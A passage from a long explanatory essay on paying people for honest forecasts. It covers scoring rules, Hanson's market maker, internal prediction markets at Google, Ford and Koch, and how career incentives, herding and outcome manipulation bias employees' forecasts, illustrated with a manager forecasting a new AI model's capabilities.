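With many questions, the organizer can average these chances across all of them, and forecasters still do best by reporting honestly. Witkowski and colleagues also propose holding a separate lottery on each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster then becomes almost certain to win as the number of independent questions grows. But this version encourages honest reports only if learning about one question would not change anyone's beliefs about the others. Several questions about one new model would violate that condition,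 since a model that does unexpectedly well on one test will probably do well on others. For those questions, the manager would have to use the averaged version and accept that the prize will often go to a mediocre forecaster.

Metaculus's compromise is to divide a tournament's prize pool in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total score. The total is the sum of the differences between the forecaster's logarithmic scores and the average of the others'. Anyone with a negative total gets nothing. Sylvain explains in *New Tournament Scoring* that unsquared totals would have spread the money too thinly to reward the best forecasters. In past tournaments, the new formula would have given the top forecaster an average of 21% of the pool, compared with 41% under the earlier one. Metaculus's *Introducing simpler fairer tournament scores* adds that one user had sometimes won more than 90%,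 which discouraged those who fell behind.

Squaring gives forecasters some reason to gamble, but less as the tournament goes on. Suppose a forecaster with 100 points can take a gamble that adds or subtracts 50 with equal chance. The average of 150² and 50² is 12,500, compared with 10,000 if she doesn't gamble, so the gamble raises her expected share by about 25%. If she had 1,000 points, the same gamble would raise it by only 0.25%. This is why Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" only for tournaments with enough independent questions.

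### Paying traders to move the price

The payments so far go to people who forecast separately. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, turned a scoring rule into a market by letting people take turns changing a single forecast. Each person earns the score of the new forecast and pays the score of the one it replaced. Under the logarithmic version, a trader who moves the price from *p*₀ to *p*₁ receives

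*b* × ln(*p*₁ / *p*₀) if the event happens

*b* × ln((1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀)) if it does not

where *b* sets the size of the stakes. If *b* is 100, a trader who moves the price from 0.50 to 0.80 earns $47 if the event happens and loses $92 if it doesn't. In an ordinary market display, she would be buying about 139 contracts for $92. If she believes 80%, she expects to gain about $19, and stopping at any other price would earn her less on average.

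Suppose a second trader then moves the price from 0.80 to 0.60. He loses $29 if the event happens and earns $69 if it does not. If it happens, the two traders together receive $18, which is what one person would have earned by moving the price from 0.50 to 0.60. The steps in between cancel, so the sponsor pays only for the move from the first price to the last, however many people trade. If she starts the price at 0.50, she can lose at most 100 × ln 2, or $69. If she starts it at 0.10 because she thinks the event is unlikely, she could lose $230 if it happens, but her expected loss is at most about $33.

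Hanson's automated market maker works this way. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) describes it as a simple scoring rule when few people trade and a market maker when many do. If only one of the manager's forty colleagues takes part, that person still has a reason to move the price to her own estimate.

A trader who plans to return later could first push the price the wrong way, hope that others follow her, and then profit by correcting it. If nobody trades in between, she loses nothing by doing this, because the false move and its reversal cancel out. If someone else corrects the price first, she takes a loss on the false move.

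### Caution and small payments

These proofs assume that people care only about their average payment. A cautious person accepts a lower average to avoid a bad result. Suppose each doubling of wealth is worth the same to a forecaster, and her only wealth will be a payment proportional to one minus her Brier score. If she believes 80%, her best report is about 70%. In Hanson's market, a trader with the same belief and caution, and $100 in total wealth, would move the price from 0.50 to about 0.66. The effect nearly disappears when the payment is small compared with a person's savings. A lottery for a fixed prize avoids the effect, because everyone wants the best chance of winning.

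When payments are small, a forecaster loses very little by reporting a probability slightly different from the one she believes. An error of ten percentage points adds only 0.01 to her expected Brier score, which costs her $1 if *k* is $100. A busy colleague therefore has little reason to work out whether she believes 20% or 30%, and she may just type a round number. The rule is still proper, but that only means she can't expect to earn more by lying.

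It also pays little for research. Suppose an afternoon of reading would move a colleague from 30% to either 10% or 50%, with equal chance. Her expected Brier score would improve from 0.21 to 0.17, which is worth $4. To make the afternoon worth $200, the manager would have to raise *k* to $5,000. If she also paid each person $5,000 times one minus their Brier score, so that nobody would owe her money, forty colleagues who did the reading would collect about $166,000 for a single question. It would be far cheaper to pay people directly for their time and add a modest score payment to give them a reason to report what they find. But a modest payment can be enough only for people with no other stake in the answer, and the engineer's $2.25 is small compared with what an on-time launch may be worth to her.

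## Prediction markets inside companies

Companies have run experiments similar to the manager's since the late 1990s, asking employees to trade on deadlines, sales and product quality, usually for small prizes. Some of the traders worked on the projects they were forecasting. More than a hundred companies had tried it by 2009, according to *Corporate Applications of Prediction Markets* (2009), an issue of The Journal of Prediction Markets edited by the economist Koleman Strumpf. Strumpf explains that these markets appeal to companies because middle managers decide which information reaches executives and may leave out whatever reflects badly on them. Their staff have little reason to contradict them and may suffer if they do. In an anonymous market, staff could report bad news without going through a manager.

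### Siemens and Hewlett-Packard

The German engineering group Siemens ran one of the first trials, on whether a software project would meet its deadline. The company's planning tools suggested that it could, but the traders were practically certain that it would not, and the project missed the deadline. Hewlett-Packard worked with researchers at Caltech on markets in future printer sales, and the market prices were more accurate than the company's own forecasts. Each trial had only about 20 to 60 traders. They traded for real money but risked little of their own, because the companies either gave them a starting portfolio or matched their deposits.

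*Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* cites both trials as typical of the optimistic academic literature. Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, of the forecasting group Samotsvety, wrote the report in 2021 for Upstart, a lending company that was considering a market of its own. The trials are weak evidence of accuracy. One missed deadline can't show that traders usually beat planning tools, because a group that was pessimistic about every project would also have predicted it. Hewlett-Packard seems to have stopped using its market once the collaboration with Caltech ended.

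### Google, Ford and Koch Industries

Much better evidence comes from *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), in which the economists Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied markets at Google, Ford and a basic materials company that they call Firm X. In a 2013 draft, they identified Firm X as Koch Industries, which refines oil and makes chemicals, paper and synthetic fibers.

| | Google | Ford | Koch Industries |
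|---|---|---|---|
| Period studied | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
| Who could trade | All employees | Staff in marketing, engineering and vehicle design | 58 hand-picked employees |
| People who traded | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Markets | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Trades | 70,706 | 9,258 | 12,655 |
| Main topics | Quarterly company goals | Weekly vehicle sales; interest in new car features | Commodity prices, economic statistics, politics |
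| Rewards | $10,000 raffle each quarter; published rankings | Raffle of several $100 gift certificates | Recognition for the best traders |

A group of Google employees that included Cowgill started the company's markets as a side project. Most were about whether Google would meet its quarterly goals, such as launching a product on time or reaching a certain number of Gmail users. The markets covered more than 60% of these goals, and the organizers left out projects too secret to open to everyone. Google showed the prices on its intranet home page. About a third of the markets were just for fun. In *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (2008), Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that trading in the fun markets and the serious ones rose and fell together, so the fun markets may have attracted traders.

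Google gave every trader the same amount of play currency at the start of each quarter and converted what they held at the end into raffle tickets. The prizes came to between $25 and $100 per active trader. A raffle like this encourages honest trading if the total amount of currency is fixed. The total was nearly fixed at Google, which had no automated market maker, so one trader's gain was another's loss. Ford and Koch used Hanson's logarithmic market maker, which can add currency or take it away. Ford also used a raffle, while Koch paid nothing and publicized its most successful traders.

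Contracts below 20 cents at Koch were, if anything, slightly too cheap. The company's recognition system should have pushed their prices too high by encouraging traders to gamble on contracts that occasionally pay a lot, but it did no visible harm.

### How accurate the prices were

Ford's experts forecast weekly sales of each vehicle model, and the company uses those forecasts to plan purchasing and production. For six models, the researchers compared the official forecast with the market's price just before the experts issued it, 11 days before the week it covered. Google and Koch had no official forecasts for comparison, so the researchers inferred the experts' expectations from how they set up the markets. At Google, for instance, the Gmail product manager might divide the possible number of new users into five ranges that seemed equally likely. The middle of the third range is then roughly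 the manager's median forecast.

| Market | Questions | Market's mean squared error, as a share of the expert's | Probability of such a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, weekly sales | 78 | 0.74 | 10.4% |
| Google, demand for products | 52 | 0.73 | 0.004% |
| Koch, economic statistics in several ranges | 185 | 0.92 | 0.2% |
| Koch, above or below one threshold | 296 | 0.91 | 0.2% |

The markets did better in all four comparisons. Ford's market is usually described as having a 25% lower mean squared error than its experts, but squaring exaggerates the difference. If the experts' forecasts typically missed by 1,000 vehicles, the market's would have missed by about 860. Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015) quotes the journal version's p-value for Ford, also 0.104, which misses the usual standard for statistical significance. The 78 questions cover six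 car models over only 13 weeks, and a bad week for car sales affects all six models at once, so the effective sample is smaller than 78.

Ford is still the fairest comparison, because the vast majority of its traders couldn't see the official forecasts. Traders at Google and Koch could see the ranges and thresholds that the experts had chosen, so they started with the experts' opinion and only had to improve it a little. The experts there may also have put less effort into setting up a market than Ford's experts put into forecasts used to run its factories.

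Ford would have predicted sales best by combining the market's forecast with the experts'. In the best combination Cowgill and Zitzewitz found, the market had a weight of 0.67 and the experts 0.38, so the experts' forecasts contained information that the market price had missed. At Koch, the experts' forecasts added almost nothing to the market price.

Prices at Google and Koch were also roughly calibrated. The exception was Ford's other set of markets, in which employees predicted whether a proposed feature would reach a certain level of interest in a focus group. On average, these contracts paid out about 11 cents less than traders paid for them, and the overpricing affected contracts priced below about 70 cents. Features with mixed support among employees never reached the required level. The market maker started every price at 50 cents, which could have held prices up, but the overpricing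 remained after a hundred trades.

The 2013 draft treats the overpricing of features at Ford as optimism, but the published version names Google as the company with an optimism bias. At Ford, betting on a good outcome always meant buying, so the data can't separate optimistic traders from traders who prefer buying to selling. The data also cover only 15 days of feature trading. Ford then began settling the contracts by the final market price instead of the focus group results, so traders were guessing what other traders would guess. In 2011 Ford announced that it had decided against a built-in vacuum cleaner and a Ford-branded bike carrier on the basis of trading. Overpricing is more likely to make a company keep a bad feature than reject a good one, so this bias makes those two decisions look safer.

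The three companies are not a random sample. *Corporate prediction markets work well, given time* (2015), an economics blog post about the study, points out that bad markets tend to close early and leave nothing to study, and that the researchers could only use companies willing to share data. Cowgill also helped create Google's markets and worked full-time at Google until 2009.

### Optimism at Google

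Cowgill and colleagues found in 2008 that traders in Google's internal markets overpriced outcomes good for the company by about 10 percentage points. In markets with two outcomes, the contract on the better one cost an average of 46 cents and paid out about 20. Google advised its teams to set goals they would meet about 65% of the time. Traders expected fewer successes than that, but still too many. These averages count every trade, so a few busy markets on missed goals have a large effect on them.

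Almost all of this bias came from questions about whether projects would finish on time. In the 2013 draft, traders overpriced on-time completion by about 24 points, after allowing for other errors in the prices. They showed no statistically significant bias on demand or product quality, and they were too pessimistic about outside news. Employees have the most direct control over whether projects finish on time, and a manager might judge them on it. This pattern is consistent with people like the manager's engineer bidding up their own launches.

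Other evidence suggests that much of the optimism was sincere. When Google's share price rose by 2%, prices for good outcomes were 3 to 4 points higher than on an average day, and the effect disappeared within two days. Employees trying to impress a boss would have no reason to try harder the day after the stock rose. New hires were also more optimistic than other employees. Most came straight from university, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that they mistook the company's goals for forecasts. They conclude that strategic trading, overconfidence, changing moods and inexperience all contributed.

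Google's records of job assignments let the researchers study the people with the most to gain. They defined insiders as people on the project a market was about and friends of those people. Insiders made about 10% of the trades and were more likely to be on the optimistic side. This optimism was statistically clearer for the friends than for the team members, although the estimates for the two groups were about the same size.

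Insiders did not systematically make or lose money, but this doesn't rule out deliberate distortion. Someone who knowingly buys at too high a price should lose money on average, and the estimate for team members is so uncertain that they could have been losing ten cents a contract, as much as the manager's engineer gave up to protect her launch. The study can't show whether people like her are common.

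Other employees with relevant knowledge pushed prices the other way. Programmers, who presumably knew a lot about software deadlines, earned about nine cents a contract more than other traders. Long-serving software engineers at the headquarters were, as a group, less optimistic and more profitable than the rest. Traders with good past results also tended to bet against optimistic outcomes.

The bias shrank over time. Cowgill and Zitzewitz estimate that good outcomes were overpriced by about 21 points when the markets opened in 2005 and not at all by the end of the sample in 2007. Experienced traders sold overpriced contracts, and less successful traders were more likely to drop out. Only 36% of one quarter's traders took part in the next. The decline also counts against a purely strategic explanation, because the wish to look good to management presumably didn't disappear between 2005 and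 2007.

In a typical market at Google, optimism was negligible in the first few trades and grew to about 16 points after a hundred, so the manager couldn't fix an overly hopeful price by leaving the market open longer. She would need many questions over several quarters, or she could measure the bias on early questions and correct for it.

She would also need people without a stake in the launch. At Google, such people could join because the markets were open to the whole company. If she lets in only the forty people who know about the new model, most of those who know enough to correct the engineer will also have a stake.

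Where employees sit also affects how they trade. Cowgill and colleagues found that traders who shared an office held the most similar positions, and that the similarity fell with distance along the same floor. Positions were no more similar between floors of a building than between cities. Google moved its American staff to new desks about every 90 days, so the researchers could check that neighbors came to agree after they began sitting together. Forty colleagues on one floor therefore probably hold far fewer than forty independent opinions.

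Koch's markets had only 57 traders but showed no optimism bias, even at the start. Ninety-seven percent of those who traded in one month were still trading two months later, and the average trader made 220 trades, against 48 at Google. These results are encouraging for anyone running a similarly small market. But nearly all of Koch's questions were about outside events, such as inflation or the price of spandex in China. Nobody's promotion depended on those numbers, so Koch's accuracy is little evidence that employees will be honest about their own projects.

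### Why the markets rarely lasted

Google's first market and Ford's had both closed by the time the journal published the study. Most companies on the long lists of users, which include Best Buy, Intel, Nokia and Yahoo, used markets only briefly. Yagudin and colleagues say they are much more confident that company markets fail to catch on than they are about why.

Some markets depended on a few enthusiasts. Google's first market, Prophit, wound down because its founders left and nobody knew what to do with it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. Its team had also hoped to open a public version, but US law and politics around online gambling blocked the launch. Schwarz's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* dates the end of the project to 2011.

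Even an accurate market can fail to change what a company does. It helps only when employees know something that managers don't, managers would act differently if they knew it, and somebody can write the question clearly enough to settle it. Few questions meet all three conditions. Yagudin and colleagues note that forecasting sales may do little to increase them, although the forecasts may be very important in the few industries that depend on just-in-time manufacturing. If a project is going to be late, its team may already be doing whatever it can to catch up. Employees' knowledge may also reach the price less easily than economists hoped. Yagudin and colleagues cite a review that found laboratory markets much better at absorbing public information than private information.

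Companies can't run markets on some of the best questions because the forecasts must stay secret. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, said in an interview that the company most wanted probabilities on matters such as acquisitions, but anyone who saw the price of such a contract would have become an insider under securities law. Google therefore ran no markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as revenue from advertising auctions. Play money solves most of the legal problems with gambling, but employees who saw these prices would still become insiders.

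Employees' time costs more than the prizes. If twenty employees who cost between $50 and $500 an hour spend one to four hours each on a question, the company pays between $1,000 and $40,000 for the answer. Yagudin and colleagues guess that Google's markets used about $1.5 million of working time, with a range of $50,000 to $15 million. Google's prizes came to about $100,000 over the ten quarters. The benefits are harder to see, because if decisions became a little better on average, the company might not notice and would end the experiment after the trial period.

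Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies whose senior management asked for a prediction market to be shut down or limited after it forecast problems with a project. One of those projects was such a well-known failure that they thought most readers would have heard of it. They don't name the companies, so readers can't check how accurate the warnings were.

*How employees who bet can guide a company's future* (Taylor, 2010) reports similar stories from Crowdcast, a startup that ran play-money markets for large companies. At a video game company, hundreds of employees predicted the review scores of unfinished games, and their forecasts were 32% more accurate than the marketing department's. More senior employees made less accurate forecasts. In a trial at a maker of household lubricants, the market beat the official forecast on every measure, but the head of sales, a twenty-year veteran,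 ignored the results, and Crowdcast lost the contract. These accounts come from Crowdcast, which was selling the markets and had reason to blame the customer.

Some of these managers may have had better reasons than embarrassment. Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that executives may already have known about the problem, so the market mainly discouraged staff. Optimistic employees may work harder, and a company may not want to correct their optimism. Published evidence that a project is failing can also force a company to restrict its employees' share trading or tell investors early. Managers may object for less respectable reasons too. An executive whose performance is normally measured only after a launch could be judged months earlier if a market price is public. Hanson, quoted by Yagudin and colleagues, thinks that people who volunteer to run a hiring committee want someone who suits their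 allies, and don't want a number showing who would be best for the company.

There is at least one example of the opposite reaction. For six quarters, Google had set and missed the same goal of hiring a senior executive for a new team, and traders had expected the failures. At a company meeting, a senior executive joked, "I am shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company." Google then changed its plans for the team and the kind of candidate it wanted. It expected to make the hire the next quarter, and it did. The researchers hoped to test whether markets generally had this effect by randomly choosing which goals would have one, but they calculated that even Google had too few goals to detect any plausible effect.

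Microsoft ran its markets with the help of Henry Berg and Todd Proebsting, who published the formulas behind their automated market maker. At one time or another, the company rewarded traders with cash, smaller prizes such as T-shirts, or only a place on a leaderboard. An internal Microsoft review described the markets' advantages and disadvantages for uses such as forecasting project schedules, sales and outside product reviews. Yagudin and colleagues consider it more honest than the academic literature, though terse and out of date. An employee reviewing a tool for colleagues has less reason to praise it than an academic whose career depends on the tool seeming promising.

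They advised Upstart not to start an internal market, except perhaps in limited settings or for economic questions. For questions that need little inside knowledge, they preferred outside forecasters, and estimated that a Metaculus tournament would cost roughly $1,000 to $5,000. All three worked for a group that sells forecasts, so this advice was also in their interest. The advice doesn't help the manager much, because outside forecasters can't see her company's test results.

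### Google's second market

In 2020, during the uncertainty of the pandemic, a group of Google employees started another prediction market, called Gleangen. *Creating a prediction market on Google Cloud* (Schwarz and Taylor, 2021) reports more than 175,000 predictions from over 10,000 employees, seven times as many people as traded on Prophit. The questions covered the pandemic, engineering milestones and new technology. Users could mark the current forecast as too high or too low, or enter a range and say how confident they were. The software turned these answers into offers to buy and sell and matched them with opposing offers.

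Gleangen paid no cash, but successful forecasters received badges, places on a leaderboard and permission to place larger bets. Larger bets gave them more influence over the price, so the market could give more weight to people with good records, as a scored poll does. Any employee could propose a question. Open submission usually produces questions that nobody can settle, so a team of moderators checked and rewrote the proposals.

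Schwarz and Taylor describe the prices on the first 200 yes-or-no questions as fairly accurate, based on a calibration graph. Astral Codex Ten reported that the forecasts strayed from perfect calibration, but that the graph's unlabeled axes made it unclear whether they were overconfident or underconfident.

Like Prophit, Gleangen had little influence on decisions. Employees who spoke to Astral Codex Ten in 2021 had seen no sign that executives paid much attention to it. Staff used it most often to guess when they would have to return to the office. More traders and better software had made the market bigger, but had not given managers a reason to consult it.

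Google is the only large company for which there is recent evidence of a working market. In Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026), Schwarz says that he created "Google's current internal prediction market" in 2020. But Collier reports that he left the company in 2022, so his remark is weak evidence that the market is still open and no evidence about whether anyone uses it. Schwarz also told Collier that prediction markets are quickly losing value because people can now ask an AI system directly. That may be right for wars and inflation, but a public chatbot has no access to a company's unpublished test results or its engineers' private opinions of a deadline.

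## How career incentives bias forecasts at work

An engineer's private opinion about whether a deadline will be met helps the company only if she reports it honestly, and her career may give her a reason not to. A payment for accuracy gives her a reason to be honest. Adding a career reward to the scoring rule, with illustrative dollar amounts, shows which incentive is stronger.

### A career reward added to the score

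If the manager deducts *k* dollars times the Brier score, a colleague who believes *p* but reports *r* gives up *k*(*r* − *p*)² on average. Suppose a higher report also pleases the colleague's boss, and raising it from 0% to 100% would be worth *b* dollars in future pay. The colleague then chooses *r* to maximize

*br* − *k*(*r* − *p*)²

Raising the report a little brings in *b* per unit and costs 2*k*(*r* − *p*) per unit. The best report is the one at which these are equal:

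*r* = *p* + *b* / (2*k*)

A colleague who believes 30% would give these answers:

| Accuracy payment *k* | Career reward *b* | What the boss sees | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0 | Each report | 30% |
| $100 | $40 | Each report | 50% |
| $1,000 | $40 | Each report | 32% |
| $100 | $40 | Only the average of 20 anonymous reports | 31% |
| $100 | $140 or more | Each report | 100% |

Anonymity helps because one person's report counts for only a twentieth of an average of twenty, which cuts the career reward from $40 to $2. A manager who knew that *b* was $40 could subtract 20 points from a report of 50% and recover the forecaster's belief, 30%. She couldn't do that in the last row, where the reward pushes the report to 100%, because someone who believed 60% would report 100% too.

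For someone who gains from a low number, *b* is negative, and even a small reward can push their forecast for an unlikely event to zero. With *k* at $100, a career reward of $10 is enough to turn a belief of 5% into a report of 0%.

Real career rewards are probably much larger than these. Suppose the engineer will get a $5,000 bonus for an on-time launch, and forecasting 0% instead of 100% would raise the chance of one by 20 percentage points. Her *b* is then −$1,000. To keep her report within five points of her belief, the manager would have to set *k* at $10,000, twice the rate at which a single question cost $166,000.

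Anonymity also works less well against a reward like the engineer's bonus. It removes the career reward for pleasing a boss who likes optimists, because he can't trace the reports. But the engineer's bonus depends on the launch, no matter who gave the forecast. If twenty anonymous colleagues all have the same bonus and *k* is $100, each lowers their report by 25 points, so the average also falls by 25 points (or to zero, if their beliefs were below 25%).

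A career reward may also jump at a cutoff instead of rising steadily. Suppose the company will delay the launch if the engineer's forecast is 25% or higher. If she believes the probability is 30%, she can say 24% and lose about 36 cents on average. If she believes it is 80%, saying 24% costs her about $31 on average, far less than a $5,000 bonus. If she believes it is 10%, she has no reason to lie. A manager who sees many forecasts just below a cutoff should suspect that some of them are false.

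### Agreeing with the boss

The formula assumes that the company eventually learns the answer and bases pay on it. But supervisors often have to judge an employee's work long before learning the answer, if they ever do. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows that workers then have a reason to conform to the supervisor's opinion.

In the basic model described in Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men*, a boss needs to estimate some number, and an employee can work to estimate it well. The boss also has a rougher estimate of his own. If nobody will ever know more than these two estimates, he can reward the employee only for coming close to his. This encourages work, because a careful estimate tends to land nearer the truth, and the boss's estimate is usually somewhere near it too. But it also encourages the employee to guess what the boss thinks. Suppose a week of checking tells the engineer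 that a project will run twelve weeks late, but the research director has hinted that he expects six. If her reward depends on matching him, she does best by reporting a number close to six.

A larger bonus for matching the boss can make workers put in more effort but report less honestly. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. Conformity is also likely to lead the firm to centralize its decisions, since workers who repeat the boss's opinion give it little reason to delegate.

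Questions that resolve before the annual review avoid this problem, because the company can compare the engineer's forecast with what happened. The director's hint then helps her only if it is right.

### Seeming well informed

Some career incentives remain even when the outcome becomes known, because colleagues tend to remember who was right and who was wrong. Suppose well-informed people pick up signs of trouble or progress that are right 90% of the time, while poorly informed people pick up signs that are right half the time. Nobody knows which kind a particular employee is, and her manager thinks the two are equally likely. Everyone starts out 80% sure that a project will finish on time.

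One colleague now sees a sign that the project will be late. A typical sign is right 70% of the time, so she raises her probability of a late finish from 20% to 37%. If the manager asks for a plain answer, the colleague can expect the following:

- If she turns out to be right, the manager will think there is a 64% chance that she is well informed.
- If she turns out to be wrong, the manager will think there is a 17% chance.
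- By her own estimate, saying "late" therefore earns her an average of 34%, and saying "on time" earns her 47%.

She should say "on time" to protect her reputation, so the manager doesn't hear about the sign. If three colleagues each see a separate sign of this kind, their combined evidence makes a late finish 76% likely. Each of them would still say "on time", and if the manager takes their answers at face value, she will remain 80% sure of an on-time finish. If she realizes that they would say "on time" either way, she won't be fooled, but she still won't learn about the signs.

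Asking for probabilities reduces the problem, because the colleague can say 37% without having to choose a side. But it works only if the manager judges her by a proper score over many questions. If the manager only remembers which side of 50% people were on, the colleague has the same problem as before.

People are more tempted to conform when they hear others' answers first. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that a manager who cares about his reputation may rationally copy other managers' investment decisions and ignore substantial information of his own. In their model, well-informed managers tend to see the same evidence while poorly informed ones see noise, so agreeing with an earlier manager is a sign of being well informed. If both turn out to be wrong, observers may blame bad luck, but a manager who is wrong alone looks incompetent. Scharfstein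 and Stein apply the argument to decisions inside firms as well as to the stock market, and it may explain why the new hire repeats the research director's 10%.

Wanting to look well informed can also make people's forecasts bolder. People who know a lot can justify probabilities far from the base rate, so an audience may take an extreme forecast as a sign of knowledge. Until the outcome is known, Cleo's 100% chance of rain sounds more expert than Ana's 30%. If the executives hearing a forecast will have changed jobs before the question resolves, the presenter gets credit for sounding sure and avoids the embarrassment of being wrong. A first-place prize also encourages bold forecasts, even when the outcome comes quickly.

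Unequal blame can push forecasts in either direction. Suppose that a company blames a forecaster *w* times as heavily for underestimating a risk that materializes as for overestimating one that does not, and that blame otherwise grows with the square of the error. The forecaster minimizes expected blame by reporting

*r* = *wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*)

A security specialist who thinks a danger is 20% likely, and whose company blames missed dangers four times as heavily as false alarms, has an incentive to say 50%. An engineer with the same belief, on a team that blames false alarms five times as heavily as missed dangers, has an incentive to say about 5%. Neither has to be greedy or especially dishonest to answer this way. A manager who averages their answers gets 27%, fairly close to 20%, but with three engineers for every specialist she would get 16%.

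These models describe how sensible people would behave, but they don't measure how often employees behave this way. Career incentives could partly explain the optimism in Google's markets, but much of it seems to have been sincere.

### Betting on an event and then causing it

Employees can often change the event they are forecasting as well as the forecast. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models a market on whether a company project will meet its deadline. The traders are employees who disagree about the project's chances, and each can put in effort to help or hinder it. They work toward whichever outcome they have bet on.

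The two sides' efforts usually cancel only partly, and the effort that cancels is wasted. In the model's two-person version, a trader's incentive to interfere is proportional to the gap between the trader's belief and the price. If an optimist believes 50% and an equally cautious pessimist believes 10%, the model gives a price of 25%, which is 25 points from the optimist's belief and 15 from the pessimist's. If the cost of effort rises with its square, the optimist puts in five units of effort for every three the pessimist puts in against the project. Six of those eight units cancel, and the other two help the project. When the price is above 50%, the pessimist pushes harder, so the market hurts projects that were likely to succeed. In both cases the event becomes less predictable than it would have been without the market.

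This model's traders ignore their own effect on the price, and Ottaviani and Sørensen left measuring such interference in real companies to later work. The incentive to interfere also depends on the stakes. Nobody is likely to sabotage a product to win part of a $100 gift certificate, but a trader with a large position in a cash market might quietly delay one.

In *Trading On A Rigged Game*, Chakraborty and Das consider what happens when people can cooperate. They give the example of a software engineer who can delay or speed up a release. In their model, Alice trades first and Bob may trade after her. Each then decides whether to do their part of the work. The contract pays in full if both do it, half if one does, and nothing if neither does.

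In Hanson's automated market, with the stakes used earlier (*b* = 100 in his formula) and a starting price of 50%, Alice moves the price to 20% and plans not to do her part if she is confident that Bob will trade. Bob can then move the price to 0% and not do his part either, which earns Alice $47 and Bob $22. If Bob did his part instead, the contract would pay half, and the most he could earn is also $22, by moving the price back to 50%. Alice has therefore left him just enough profit to make joining her worthwhile. They never have to discuss it, because Bob can infer her plan from her trade.

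The final price in this case is a perfect forecast, but the market caused the failure it predicted. When Bob probably won't trade, he acts on what he knows about the work, Alice has to predict what he will do, and her price is informative. Chakraborty and Das conclude that a market can survive some interference as long as enough of the people who decide the outcome don't trade. But traders are often well informed because they can affect the outcome.

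Her question about the capability threshold is easy to manipulate in this way. If it resolves on whether the model passes a named test by 30 June, whoever schedules the test can make the answer "no" by holding it on 2 July. A trader who had bet on "no" would profit, even though the model would be just as capable. She could reduce the risk by fixing the test date in advance and barring whoever runs the test from trading.

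### Markets on people's own goals

Manifold users have created thousands of markets on events that one trader largely controls, such as whether that trader will finish a thesis draft by Friday. *Crowds Believe in You* used data from October 2026 to study 6,150 of these markets, in which 1,660 people asked about their own futures. The final prices implied that 49.4% of the answers would be yes, but only 45.0% were, a shortfall of 4.4 percentage points. In markets on outside events, such as elections and sports, the shortfall was 0.9 points.

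After adjusting for differences in the markets' size, length and price, the shortfall was 2.2 points larger for personal goals than for outside events. It was 1.9 points larger when the researchers compared markets opened by the same people. The shortfall was much larger where the outcome was still uncertain, at 9.4 points among personal markets with final prices between 20% and 80%.

Other traders caused much of this overpricing. Nearly all of these markets opened at the site's default of 50%, and the overpricing appeared within a day. During that day, other people's trades lowered the price of outside events by an average of 4.5 points, toward the rate at which such events happen. They lowered the price of people's goals by only 0.8 points, although people achieved those goals less than half the time. The overpricing also appeared in markets where the person with the goal never traded.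 It didn't appear when "yes" meant something the person wouldn't want, such as a relapse or an illness. Traders quickly lowered those prices by 6.4 points.

This differs from laboratory studies, where observers are usually less optimistic about a task than the person doing it. Traders on Manifold could see the person's goal but knew little about the person's habits, which may explain the difference. They may also have been rooting for the person, and the data don't show which explanation is right. Traders who had previously interacted with the person were no better than strangers at picking the winning side.

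Over the life of a personal market, trading moved the price an average of 27.8 points toward the eventual outcome. Trades by the person the market was about accounted for 10.6 of those points, or 38%. People who opened markets on outside events supplied only 9% of the correction in those markets. But nearly half of the person's contribution to a personal market came on the last day, which left little time for anyone to use it.

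Some of this probably also applies to staff who forecast their colleagues' projects. Colleagues on another team may know a project's official goal and deadline but little about its progress, like the traders on Manifold. Adding more forecasters may not remove the optimism. Showing them how often similar projects finished on time would help, since traders seemed to use base rates for outside events but not for people. It would also help if the manager asked the project's own engineers for probabilities early on, because the information that corrects the price may otherwise not arrive until the last day.

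Other parts of the study carry over less well to companies. Manifold users choose to publish their goals, and no boss reads the price, so they can bet against themselves without risking their jobs. A project lead who did this would be telling the company that she expected to fail. She might well contribute less than 38% of the correction, and her trades could make the price less accurate. But colleagues who have worked together for years may know more about each other's habits than the study's "prior interactors", who had only traded or commented in another of the person's markets.

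Subtracting the average optimism also doesn't help much. A correction learned from older markets and applied to the final prices of newer ones improved the Brier score by only 1.5%, which could have been chance. The main problem was that prices didn't separate the people who would succeed from those who would fail. The final prices of personal markets had a Brier score of 0.105, compared with 0.049 for markets on outside events. If the manager learns that her colleagues are four points too hopeful on average, she still won't know which launch will slip.

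Barring project members from trading would prevent them from profiting by sabotage, but it could deprive the market of its best source of information. A compromise is to let them publicly state a probability but not bet.

### Pushing the price

An employee who can't change the outcome may still want to change what managers believe about it. Moving the price in a thin market can be a cheap way to do this. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested price manipulation by placing random bets on 817 Manifold markets. They raised some prices by five points, lowered others by five and left a third group alone. They skipped any market where moving the price that far would have cost more than 200 units of the site's currency, or about $2.

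The gap between the two groups started at 10 points and shrank slowly:

| Time since the bets | Gap between markets pushed up and markets pushed down |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

Because the researchers chose the direction of each bet at random, news can't explain the remaining gap. Within a week, other traders reversed about 33% of the price change from a bet in markets with more traders and 17% in markets with fewer. They reversed 47% when the same question was on Metaculus, which gave them another forecast to compare with the price, and 23% when it wasn't. Both differences fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

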